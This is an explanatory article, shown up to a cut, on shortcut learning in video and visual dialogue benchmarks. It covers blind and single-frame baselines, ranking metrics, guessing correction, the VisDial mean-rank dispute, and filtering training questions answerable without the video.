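# Shortcut learning in multimodal dialogue benchmarks: when questions can be answered without the video or the full context

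## The task, its scores and what counts as a shortcut

In video-grounded dialogue, a computer system answers a series of questions about one video, and later questions can build on earlier answers. Researchers study this task because many of the uses they envision involve this kind of exchange. For example, a visually impaired person might ask what is happening in a recording, or someone away from home might ask whether the cat is still eating, and then ask a follow-up question. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of videos, questions and correct answers with an agreed scoring method. A high score ought to show that a system can combine what happens in the video with what came up earlier in the conversation. In practice, many benchmark questions can be answered without combining the two, so a system can score well while ignoring the video, the conversation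 or both.

At each turn, meaning one question and its answer, the system receives the video V, the dialogue history H and the current question Q, and has to produce the answer A. The history holds the earlier turns, but datasets differ in what else they put there and in whose answers they use. Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues (2019), in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, place a caption C, a short written description of the video, at the head of the history, so that at turn t

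H = (C, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁).

The answers here are the dataset's correct ones, which makes this a reference history. *VideoMemBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies no caption and uses a self-generated history, which contains the model's own earlier answers, right or wrong. The choice matters because a reference history gives the system a few more true facts about the video at every turn, while in a self-generated history a mistake at turn 2 can lead to a wrong answer at turn 5.

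### Four shortcuts in one short dialogue

In a hypothetical twenty-second clip, a man unlocks his front door, pockets the key, picks up a red watering can, waters a fern on the floor and puts the can on a windowsill. The caption is "A man comes home and waters a plant." Someone who has not seen the clip asks four questions about it.

A system that never received the video could answer the question "What does he unlock the door with?" from its wording and some general knowledge. It would say "a key" and be right nearly every time. Researchers use the term "language prior" for what the wording of a question and its answer options reveals about the answer.

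The answer to "What does he do once he is inside?" is that he waters a plant. Nobody could guess that reliably, since people do many things when they come home, but the caption reveals it. A summary or a transcript of him talking to the plant might also reveal it.

The question "What colour is the watering can?" and the video's caption give no help with the answer, but a single still frame that shows the can is enough. A system can therefore answer correctly without understanding motion or the order of events.

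A question is context-dependent if it cannot be answered correctly without at least one earlier turn, even with the full video. Suppose one turn mentions a man's watering can and the next asks, "Where does he leave it?" If the can is the only object he puts down in the clip, a system with the video and no history could still answer "on the windowsill", so the question is not context-dependent, despite the pronoun. If he also dropped an umbrella by the door, the question would be ambiguous without the earlier turn, so it would be context-dependent.

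Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in a cooking video. A question about how much of "that ingredient" the cook uses requires no memory if the video contains only one ingredient. They therefore require necessity, meaning that a question becomes unanswerable when the earlier turn it depends on is removed. They also forbid leakage, which is restating information that the system should have recalled. If an earlier answer was "the flour in the red bowl", a question about "the flour identified earlier" leaks that the ingredient was flour.

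A question can be open to several shortcuts. A still from the last second of the imagined clip shows the can on the windowsill, so that frame alone is also nearly enough to answer the fourth question.

### How VisDial and AVSD collected their dialogues

Much of the early evidence comes from two datasets. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) introduced the older one, VisDial, which consists of conversations about photographs. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chatted live about each photograph. The questioner saw only a one-line caption, while the answerer also saw the photograph. Each conversation consisted of ten question-answer pairs, and the released version 0.9 contains about 1.2 million pairs on some 123,000 images.

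Das and colleagues deliberately hid the picture from the questioner, because people who can see a picture tend to ask about things that are in it, and their questions then reveal part of the answer. In a pilot, the researchers gave the questioner a heavily blurred photograph instead of the caption, and got questions about pink patches in the corner.

A system tested on VisDial ranks 100 candidate answers instead of writing its own. The candidates are the answer the human gave, the answers to the 50 most similar questions asked about other images, the 30 most popular answers in the dataset, and enough random answers to reach 100. This procedure often puts several good answers on the list, such as both "yes" and "yeah".

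Alamri and colleagues adapted the chat to video to create AVSD. Their clips come from Charades, a collection of 11,816 home videos, about 30 seconds long on average, in which paid volunteers act out short household scripts. The answerer watched the clip and read the script. The questioner saw three still frames, from the beginning, middle and end, and after ten questions wrote a summary of what had probably happened. When the instructions said to "chat about the video", questioners asked about furniture and clothes, so the designers told them to "investigate what is happening" and got more questions about actions. AVSD has 118,160 question-answer pairs, each with 100 candidate answers chosen as in VisDial. The systems receive the caption, which the questioner never saw, so questioners could unknowingly ask for facts that the caption already gave the system.

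### The scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Free-form answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, require a judgment about what counts as correct, and recent benchmarks use a language model to make that judgment. For example, Hu and colleagues use GPT-5.4 mini to mark each open-ended response right or wrong.

Ranking 100 candidates requires other measures. Recall at k is the percentage of questions for which the correct answer ranks in the top k. Mean rank is the average position of the correct answer, so lower is better. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so a correct answer scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.02 in fiftieth. Alamri and colleagues multiply MRR by 100. A random ordering of 100 candidates gives a recall at 1 of 1%, a mean rank of 50.5 and an MRR of about 0.05.

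These measures can rank the same two systems differently. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) compares a system that ranks the correct answer first on five questions and tenth on five others with a system that ranks it second on all ten.

| Score | Five at rank 1, five at rank 10 | All ten at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1 | 50% | 0% |
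| Recall at 5 | 50% | 100% |
| MRR | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Mean rank | 5.5 | 2 |

Disagreement between these scores has already led to one public dispute. Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) showed in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* that a system without access to the image could nearly match the best models on mean rank. Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) replied in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* that the same system was far behind on MRR and recall.

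All of these scores treat one candidate as correct and the other 99 as wrong, which is harsh on a system that prefers "yeah" to "yes". Das, Parikh and Batra therefore asked four people to mark every acceptable candidate. The relevance of a candidate is the fraction of the four who accepted it, and K is the number of candidates that at least one person accepted. The score, normalized discounted cumulative gain or NDCG, starts from a sum over the top K places, which *Image-Question-Answer Synergistic Network for Visual Dialog* (2019) writes out as

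DCG = Σ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to K,

and divides it by the same sum for the best possible ordering. Suppose the annotators gave "yes" and "yeah" a relevance of 1, "I think so" 0.5 and everything else 0. Then K is 3 and the ideal ordering earns 1 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 1.88. A system that ranks "yes", "no", "yeah" earns 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, for an NDCG of about 0.80. The annotations are noisy, however. Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues found that in about 21% of the annotated validation examples the annotators had given no relevance at all to the answer from the original chat.

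Some studies have the system write its own answer and compare its wording with one or more reference answers. CIDEr, a score from image captioning, compares single words and short word sequences, giving more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. METEOR matches single words and penalises scattered matches. BLEU and ROUGE also measure word overlap. Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues favour CIDEr and METEOR because both agree well with human judgement, whereas Das and colleagues avoided METEOR, BLEU and ROUGE, saying that they agree poorly with it in dialogue. Word overlap can misrepresent meaning. For example, "Yes, he leaves the room" and "No, he never leaves the room" share most of their words but contradict each other, while "on the windowsill" and "by the window" share almost none but could describe the same place.

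### What a shortcut is, and three claims about it

The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under different or harder conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions changed it could only guess, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one the researchers wanted.

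Dialogue benchmarks need a slightly wider definition, in which a shortcut is any way to reach the correct answer without using the ability the designers set out to measure. This covers systems that read their answers off captions. Such a system may keep working on new videos as long as every video has a caption, so it never fails in the way that would reveal a shortcut, but its score doesn't show whether it can follow a video.

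Geirhos and colleagues distinguish between the shortcut opportunities in a dataset, the rule a model ends up with, and the underlying ability. This separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a shortcut exists in the data, that a given model uses it, and that the model lacks the intended ability. If a text-only system answers the question about the key, a shortcut exists, but a particular video model may have answered by tracking the man's hand instead. A model that did rely on the wording might still recognise a key when the wording gives no help.

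Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, states that a successful test on partial input shows only that a cue exists. To find out whether a judge follows the cue, the study moves the cue within the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes the same distinction for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An equivalent test for the imagined clip would film the man opening the door with a keypad. A model that still answers "a key" has been relying on the wording. Showing that a model lacks an ability also requires that it fail on questions that offer no shortcut.

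Ordinary test results do not show whether a model used the image, because its answer looks the same either way. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison between a model's responses with and without the image as a proxy for image use.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for interpreting animal behaviour. By default, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its result. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but it is not evidence that the model lacks it. Geirhos and colleagues also say that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

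### Removing an input

The standard test for shortcuts is input ablation, which means removing one input and measuring how far the score falls. A blind baseline is the score without the image or video, and a single-frame baseline is the score with one still frame in place of the video. Researchers run these tests in two ways, which can give very different scores.

One way to test for shortcuts is to train a new model from scratch on only part of the input and test it on that same part. Das and colleagues did this on VisDial and Alamri and colleagues on AVSD, and in both cases a text-only model came fairly close to the full one. The other way is to withhold part of the input from an already trained model at test time. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 benchmark questions without the images or videos, and did not mention that anything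 was missing. Across six benchmarks, two of them about video, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy.

Retraining a model on the reduced input measures how much information about the answers a model can learn to extract from that input. Withholding part of the usual input from an already trained model measures how that particular model behaves without it. The two results can differ for at least three reasons.

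A trained model may fail on reduced input because that input is unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier that scored 76.68% on intact pictures fell to 0.5% on the blanked ones, while a new classifier trained on blanked pictures scored 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, but the first classifier could not use it. A large drop in score after withholding an input is therefore weak evidence that the input was indispensable.

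Withholding an input and retraining without it can also give different results when inputs are redundant. Suppose the caption and the video both show that the man is watering his plant, and a trained model relies on the video. Its score falls if the video is withheld, but a new model trained without the video learns to use the caption and scores almost as well. Retraining correctly shows that the benchmark can be solved from text, but it wrongly suggests that the original model wasn't using the video. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that the retrained model is no longer the original one.

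The third reason, by contrast, is that withholding input can make a shortcut look smaller than it is. A general-purpose model may not have learned the patterns in a particular benchmark, whereas a model trained on that benchmark has. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the average radiologist and all the leading multimodal models (models that accept images as well as text) they compared it with.

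The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model does without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that an explicit invitation to guess makes the model more cautious, though they describe this explanation as inferential. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who test for shortcuts by asking a model to guess will probably miss some questions that can be answered without the image.

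The choice between the methods often depends on cost. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that retraining is expensive and raises the question of whether it is always necessary. Outsiders can query the largest commercial models but not train them from scratch, so withholding is usually the only practical choice. Training a small stand-in, as Asadi and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

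### Correcting for guessing

A blind system that scores 40% on multiple-choice questions has not found a shortcut in 40% of them, because some of its correct answers are luck. Let a be the blind accuracy and k the number of options. Suppose the system finds the answer to a share s of the questions by some cue, and picks uniformly at random on the rest. Then

a = s + (1 − s)/k, which rearranges to s = (k·a − 1)/(k − 1).

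With a = 40% and k = 4, this gives (1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.2. The system answers 20% of the questions correctly by something other than uniform guessing. It guesses on the other 80% and gets a quarter of them right, which adds the remaining 20 percentage points.

Correcting for guessing also changes comparisons between scores. If the same system scores 70% with the video and 40% without it, it keeps 57% of its accuracy when the video is removed. After correction, the scores are 60% and 20%, so it keeps one third. The 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report is a ratio of uncorrected accuracies, and one of their six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where random guessing scores 50%. Some of the accuracy their models kept is therefore due to chance, and how much depends on the mix of question formats.

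The formula assumes that a system either knows the answer or has no idea, but real cues are often partial. A system that can rule out two of four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50%. The formula then gives s = 33%, even though the system doesn't know the full answer to any question. So s is better read as the share of questions fully answerable by shortcut that would produce the same accuracy than as a count of bad questions. Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 questions, a blind accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, which the correction raises to 6.5.

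### From a strong blind baseline to a verdict on the benchmark

Concluding from a high blind score that the benchmark does not test vision requires five premises, each open to objection.

1. *The blind system does better than chance.* Chance is not always 1/k. If option C happens to be correct 40% of the time, a system that always picks C scores 40% without reading anything. That is a defect in the benchmark, but shuffling the options cures it and leaves the questions as they were.

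2. *The success comes from the questions and not from memory.* Models trained on large parts of the web may have met the test items along with their answers. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming the dataset raised accuracy, and they suspect leaked test items as part of the reason. Memorised answers spoil the score of the model concerned without showing that the questions are badly written. The text-only X-ray model largely escapes this objection, since the language model behind it came out a year before the benchmark did.

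3. *Systems that receive the video take the same route as the blind one.* This is the gap between a shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a model uses, and a blind score cannot close it. Edited videos could. If the blind and the full system made the same unusual mistakes, that would also count for something.

4. *A correct answer to a blind-answerable question is no evidence of vision.* Of the five this is probably the hardest to dispute, but it leaves alone the margin by which a system does better with the video than without. If a model goes from 40% to 70%, the video has made a difference, and Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting that difference in place of the bare accuracy. The 30 points are a net figure, gains minus losses: the video may have helped on 35% of the questions and misled the model on 5%.

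5. *What is true of the blind-answerable questions is true of the benchmark.* If the corrected share is 20%, the blind result gives no ground for dismissing the other four fifths.

A more modest conclusion still holds despite these objections. The overall score overstates how much vision contributed, and it is not enough to show that a system used the video. Asadi and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that current evaluations often cannot show whether a model used the images. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

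A weak blind baseline does not show that a benchmark is sound, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together gave the label. A with B always meant "follows", A with F "contradicts" and A with D "neither", and the other code words combined in the same way. One code word alone does not reveal the label, so a system given only one of the sentences cannot exploit the pattern. In a stripped-down version containing only the nine code-word pairs, such a system can do no better than chance. A system given both sentences can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

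They then found a case in the unaltered dataset. A classifier scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, so that one word solved 15% of the examples that had looked too hard for a shortcut. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the word "camera". A person wouldn't see a contradiction there, but children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

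Some questions about a video can be answered from a single frame. A system can't work out the colour of the watering can from the question or the caption, but one still frame shows it. A benchmark made up only of such questions would pass a blind test without showing whether a system can follow events in time. Similarly, "Where does he leave it?" requires the picture but not the earlier turns. Each of the four shortcuts therefore needs its own ablation. Passing all four ablations rules out only those four shortcuts, since, as Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every shortcut a model might use.

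## Answering from the question alone

Suppose a benchmark asked what the man in a clip unlocks his door with, and offered "a key", "a banana", "a sock" and "a spoon". A system that never received the clip would pick the key, perhaps because "a key" is a common answer in the dataset, because the other options are absurd, because people generally open doors with keys, or because the question and its answer were in the system's training data. The blind score would be the same in each case, but a designer would have to fix each problem differently.

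### Where a language prior comes from

The simplest shortcut is to choose common answers. On VisDial, Das and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the question and ranks the 100 candidates by how common such answers are in the training data. It ranked the human's answer first 23.55% of the time, compared with 1% for a random ordering. VQA is an older dataset of single questions whose writers could see the picture. Answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time. VisDial hid the picture from the questioner, which reduced the bias toward "yes". In VQA, 61.40% of yes/no answers are "yes", compared with 46.96% in VisDial.

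A question's wording also restricts the form of its answer. "How many" calls for a number and "what colour" for a colour. Another of Das and colleagues' baselines finds the 20 most similar training questions and ranks candidate answers by their similarity to the answers to those questions. Without using the image, it reached a recall at 1 of 35.93%.

Multiple-choice questions can also have implausible wrong options. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a person is pouring cooking oil, with the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok as options. Other questions, such as what someone relies on while descending a cliff (a rope), need only general knowledge, which language models acquire from the very large collections of text used in pretraining. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a model given no video frames answered every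 question about clinical safety correctly, but scored 50%, the chance level, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

A blind score cannot separate any of these sources from memorised test items. Asadi and colleagues found that about three quarters of the questions in three image benchmarks were answered correctly without the image by at least one of three models. They attribute this to a mixture of leaked test items, hidden regularities in the questions and known frequencies (of diseases, for instance), and say it does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are poor.

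Telling apart the causes of a high blind score requires another change to the test. If new wrong options lower the score, the old ones probably contained cues to the answers. Testing a model older than the benchmark rules out memorisation. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes a run that removes the question but keeps the image and the options. A high score in that run suggests that the options contain cues, but the model might instead have inferred the question from the image. Removing both the image and the question would be a cleaner test of the options.

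### VisDial without the image

Das and colleagues trained separate models on different combinations of question, image and history. Their generative models learn to write an answer word by word, and rank candidate answers by the probability they assign to each. Their discriminative models learn to pick the human's answer from a list of 100 candidates. The table shows results on version 0.9.

| System and input | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | MRR | Mean rank |
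|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency only | 23.55% | 48.52% | 0.374 | 26.50 |
| Similar training questions | 35.93% | 54.07% | 0.457 | 18.93 |
| Generative, question only | 39.78% | 60.58% | 0.505 | 17.89 |
| Best generative, all inputs | 42.29% | 62.85% | 0.526 | 17.06 |
| Discriminative, question only | 41.24% | 70.45% | 0.551 | 7.08 |
| Best discriminative, all inputs | 45.55% | 76.22% | 0.597 | 5.46 |

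The question-only discriminative model reached about 90% of the best model's recall at 1. Part of the remaining gap comes from the best model's better architecture rather than from its extra inputs. With the same architecture, adding the image to the question raised recall at 1 from 41.24% to 43.33%, and adding the history as well raised it to 43.82%.

Training on the candidate lists made a much larger difference to mean rank than the image did. Without an image, this training improved mean rank from 17.89 to 7.08. Das and colleagues explain that discriminative models can adapt to biases in how the options were chosen, and they call it debatable whether exploiting those biases is progress. Some of the gain may not come from these biases, since the models are also trained on the same task used to test them.

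The small contribution of the image could mean that the questions rarely need it, or that the models of 2016 were bad at using it. A study with human participants helps distinguish these explanations. Using 100 images from an earlier release, Das and colleagues asked people to rank answers at each of the ten turns, with or without the image and the history. Ranking 100 candidates would have been too tedious, so people saw only the original answer and the nine that one of the models had ranked highest. Three people did each task, and the best model ranked the same ten answers.

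| Who ranked, and with what | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | MRR | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 25.10% | 67.37% | 0.441 | 4.19 |
| People, question and history | 30.31% | 70.53% | 0.485 | 3.91 |
| People, question and image | 46.12% | 82.54% | 0.619 | 2.92 |
| People, all inputs | 48.03% | 83.76% | 0.635 | 2.83 |
| Best model, all inputs | 36.86% | 69.39% | 0.553 | 3.48 |

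Das and colleagues conclude that people outperform the best model even without seeing the image, citing their recall at 5 of 70.53% against the model's 69.39%. The conclusion is weak, since a score near 70% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, more than the difference between the two. The model, which has the image, also scores higher than people without it on the other three measures, and by a wide margin on recall at 1.

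Seeing the image raised people's recall at 1 by 21 points without the history and by 18 points with it. The image therefore held a good deal of information about the answers, and the models' small gains from it partly reflect their own limits. People also used the history to learn how the original answerer tended to phrase things, which helped them choose between similar candidates.

### Matching questions to answers by correlation

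In 2018, Massiceti and colleagues asked how well a far simpler system could do on VisDial using the question alone. They used canonical correlation analysis, a method dating from 1936.

1. A pretrained program, FastText, turns every word into a list of 300 numbers, such that words with similar uses get similar lists. Averaging over the words gives one vector x for each question and one vector y for each answer.

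2. The method then looks for weights u and v that make the weighted sums uᵀx and vᵀy rise and fall together as closely as possible over the training pairs. In symbols, it maximises corr(uᵀx, vᵀy). One such pair of weights might, for example, give high values to questions that begin "how many" and to answers that contain numbers.

3. It repeats this for further pairs of weights, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has 300. In practice a single matrix equation (a generalised eigenvalue problem) yields them all at once, along with a number for each that measures its strength. The stronger pairs count for more in what follows.

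4. At test time, the system applies the weights to the new question and to each of the 100 candidates, and ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between the results.

The model consists of two 300-by-300 tables, or 180,000 parameters, and takes two seconds to fit on an ordinary processor. One of the neural networks in the comparison has 17 million parameters and took about 55 hours to train.

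On version 0.9, the correlation model had a mean rank of 16.21. The best generative model of the time had 14.23, and the lowest among Das and colleagues' generative models was 16.79. Massiceti and colleagues left out discriminative models, which have much lower mean ranks, because they think choosing from a list is the wrong task. A variant that also used images in training did worse, at about 18.3, but it ignored the image at test time, so its score doesn't show whether the image would have helped.

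They also looked at cases in which the correlation model ranked the human's answer low. For example, the human answered "No" to "Does she have long hair?", and the model ranked that answer 41st, below "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short". They automatically split each candidate list into answers that correlate well with the question and answers that correlate poorly. The human's answer was in the well-correlated group for 86.95% of questions. They take this as a sign that the group contains many equally good answers, which overstates the result because the split measures only how well an answer suits the question. "Yes" and "no" both suit "Is it sunny?", although only one can be true of the picture.

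The evidence about what the neural models were doing is suggestive but limited. Online demonstrations of two such models were given a photograph of a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural, along with questions unrelated to it. The answer to "How old is the baby?" was "About 2 years old", and the answer to "How many cows are there?" was "Three". These answers show the models following the wording of the questions, at least in these few chosen cases.

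### The reply, and a revised evaluation

In a 2019 reply, Das and colleagues objected that the critics had selected mean rank and ignored every other measure. The correlation model's recall at 1 was 16.77%, against 42.29% for their best generative model, and its MRR was 0.303, against 0.526. On both measures, the correlation model did worse than ranking by answer frequency alone. Das and colleagues also pointed out that the original VisDial paper had already published question-only results close to the full models'. They added that the two sides' scores were not directly comparable because they had used different pretrained components.

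Massiceti and colleagues replied that they had been explicit about using mean rank, and that they were criticizing the evaluation. They reran the model with other word vectors, which improved its mean rank slightly, to 15.86.

The published scores show how the correlation model could do so well on mean rank and so badly on recall. It put the right answer in the top ten for 58% of questions, against 69% for Das and colleagues' best generative neural model. If answers within the top ten are assigned the midpoint of their band of ranks, the scores imply that the right answers outside it had an average rank of about 33 for the correlation model and about 50 for the neural model. The correlation model leaves the right answer out of the top ten more often but ranks it higher when it does, presumably because even its poor guesses are the right kind of answer. Those higher ranks improve mean rank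 considerably but have no effect on recall at 1.

Massiceti and colleagues proposed a different evaluation in 2020, in which a model writes its own answer and is scored on how similar that answer is to a set of acceptable ones. Where human relevance judgements existed, the set contained the original answer and every candidate that at least one annotator had accepted. For the remaining questions, more than 99% of the dataset, they built the sets automatically. They computed the correlation between the original answer and each other candidate, and kept the candidates whose correlation was within one standard deviation of the highest.

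On questions with human judgements, they found that about 62% of the automatically chosen answers were also in the human set, but the automatic sets included only 33% of the human set's answers. Workers who saw the image accepted about 71% of the answers in the automatic sets and 81% of those in the human sets. So the automatic sets can be used to compare models on average, but a fair number of their answers are wrong for the image.

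Under this evaluation, the correlation model no longer appeared to match the neural models. It produced answers by sampling from the answers to similar training questions. On the human reference sets it scored 0.27 on METEOR, while the neural models scored between 0.48 and 0.71, and it was also last on CIDEr. The order among the neural models changed too, since the one that led on ranking measures was not the best at writing answers.

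The critics were therefore right that mean rank was a poor guide, and their own later results undercut the impression that ignoring the image has almost no effect on performance. Das and colleagues were right about the choice of measure, but their point that question-only results were already public hardly defends the dataset, since those results show the same weakness on the measures they prefer. They concede in their reply that VisDial probably contains many biases and trivial correlations that models can pick up.

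### Video benchmarks and large pretrained models

The VisDial models learned their language priors mostly from VisDial. Today's models start with general knowledge from pretraining, so they can answer many more questions without visual input. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on three benchmarks of single questions about videos, giving them the question and answer options but no video or subtitles. Video-MME covers many kinds of videos, Video-MMMU tests expert knowledge across several disciplines, and MMVU has college-level questions, though the study used only the multiple-choice ones. GPT-OSS-120B, in the last row, is a text-only model.

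| Blind accuracy | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2% | 29.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results by saying that 40–60% of questions can be answered from text, but that range is based on raw accuracy, which includes correct guesses. Corrected for guessing, the shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro are 44% on Video-MME, 57% on Video-MMMU and 54% on MMVU. For GPT-5 they are 31%, 35% and 47%. The problem is smaller than the uncorrected range suggests but still large. Later models probably do better without the video, since newer and larger models usually did in this comparison.

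Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions answerable without the video by type, and external knowledge was the largest category on Video-MMMU and MMVU. The other categories were cues in the wording, elimination of implausible options, and imagined video content that happened to be right. No category covers memorised test items, although they acknowledge that contaminated training data may have contributed.

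The Video-MME paper reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, well under the 25% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that the model had often refused to answer, and that it scored 41.4% when told not to refuse. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess. A careful blind test should therefore try several prompts and report the best score.

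Zhang and colleagues also argue that progress on these benchmarks comes mostly from better language skills, because the gain from adding the video often stays flat or shrinks in newer models. A shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that scores higher without the video has less room to improve. For example, if an old model scores 40% without the video and 70% with it, and a new one scores 60% and 80%, the gain falls from 30 points to 20, but the video halves the error rate of both models.

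### Removing blind-answerable questions from training

Training on questions that do not need the picture may teach a model to ignore it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why the usual training objective permits this. Let q be the question, v the image and a the answer. The best possible model that uses the image learns the probabilities p(a | q, v), and the best one that ignores it learns p(a | q). With the standard loss, the penalty for ignoring the image is the average of

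log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q).

If the question already determines most answers, the penalty for ignoring the image is close to zero, so training does little to make the model use it. Across the ten domains in that study, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on Video-R1-260K, a training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They gave GPT-5-mini each question without the visual input and discarded those it answered correctly, which left 181,710 questions (69.1%). They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on those by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The table gives average accuracy on the three video benchmarks when the model sees 16, 32 or 64 frames.

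| Training | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All questions | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Filtered questions | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The headline improvement of 6.2 points is the difference between the last two rows at 64 frames. Well over half of it comes from the drop in the original model's performance after training on all the questions. Filtered training improved on the original model by a steadier 2.2 to 2.4 points. The gain was 1.6 to 3.2 points on the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video, so the improvement was not limited to questions with a language shortcut.

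The filter may not have caused all of the difference. The scores for training on all questions come from Video-R1, an earlier system that also had a stage of supervised training on worked examples. Most of its deficit at 64 frames comes from MMVU, where it scored 53.2% and the model trained on the filtered questions scored 65.6%. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training shows a similar drop on MMVU, so that stage may be partly responsible. Training on a random 69.1% of the questions, with everything else equal, would be a better control.

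Stricter filtering did not consistently help. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only questions that at most one of three models could answer blind. This kept 61.1% of the data and gave slightly better averages than the simple filter, but a stricter version that kept 56.2% did worse. They suspect the stricter filter removed too much variety.

### From single questions to dialogue

Not all sets of single questions about video have this problem. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), whose questions are about recordings from a wearer's own viewpoint, the text-only model Qwen3-8B did no better than chance. Only this fairly small model was tested, and larger ones might find cues that it missed. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about the same size and scored 14 points above chance on Video-MME. Questions about what a particular person did on a particular day are probably harder to guess than questions about cooking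 or rappelling.

For images, *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. These results, like all the recent blind scores above, come from standalone questions rather than dialogue. The VisDial results come from dialogue, but the dialogue is about photographs and the models date from 2020 or earlier.

Recent work on video dialogue has concentrated on a different shortcut. When Hu and colleagues built VideoMemBench, they used a language model to check each dependent question for necessity and to check that frames from the video supported every answer. The second check confirms that the answer is in the video, but not that a system needs the video to find it. For example, frames of a man turning a key would support the answer "a key" even if a system could guess it from the question. Their tests with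 16, 32, 64 and 128 frames do not show that the video is needed either, because a model may do nearly as well with none. The best model answered only 52.3% of turns correctly with the video, which limits how much shortcuts could have raised its score.

Anyone running a blind test on dialogue also has to specify whether the system sees the history. Removing both the video and the history isolates the language prior, but if only the video is removed, the system still has earlier answers, which contain facts about what the video shows. On VisDial, the best discriminative architecture had a recall at 1 of 44.03% with the question and history but no image, only 1.5 points below its score with all three. The history included the missing image's caption.

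## Answering from text that describes the video

A system that never receives the video can still get a lot of information about it, because people who knew what happens in the video wrote much of the system's input text. In AVSD, this text consists of the caption, the earlier answers and, for some systems, the summary that the questioner wrote at the end of the dialogue.

The caption is the household script that the volunteers acted out in the video. The answerers read it before they answered and could borrow its wording. The summary was written after the dialogue, so a system given the summary while answering question 3 has a text whose author had already seen the answers to all ten questions.

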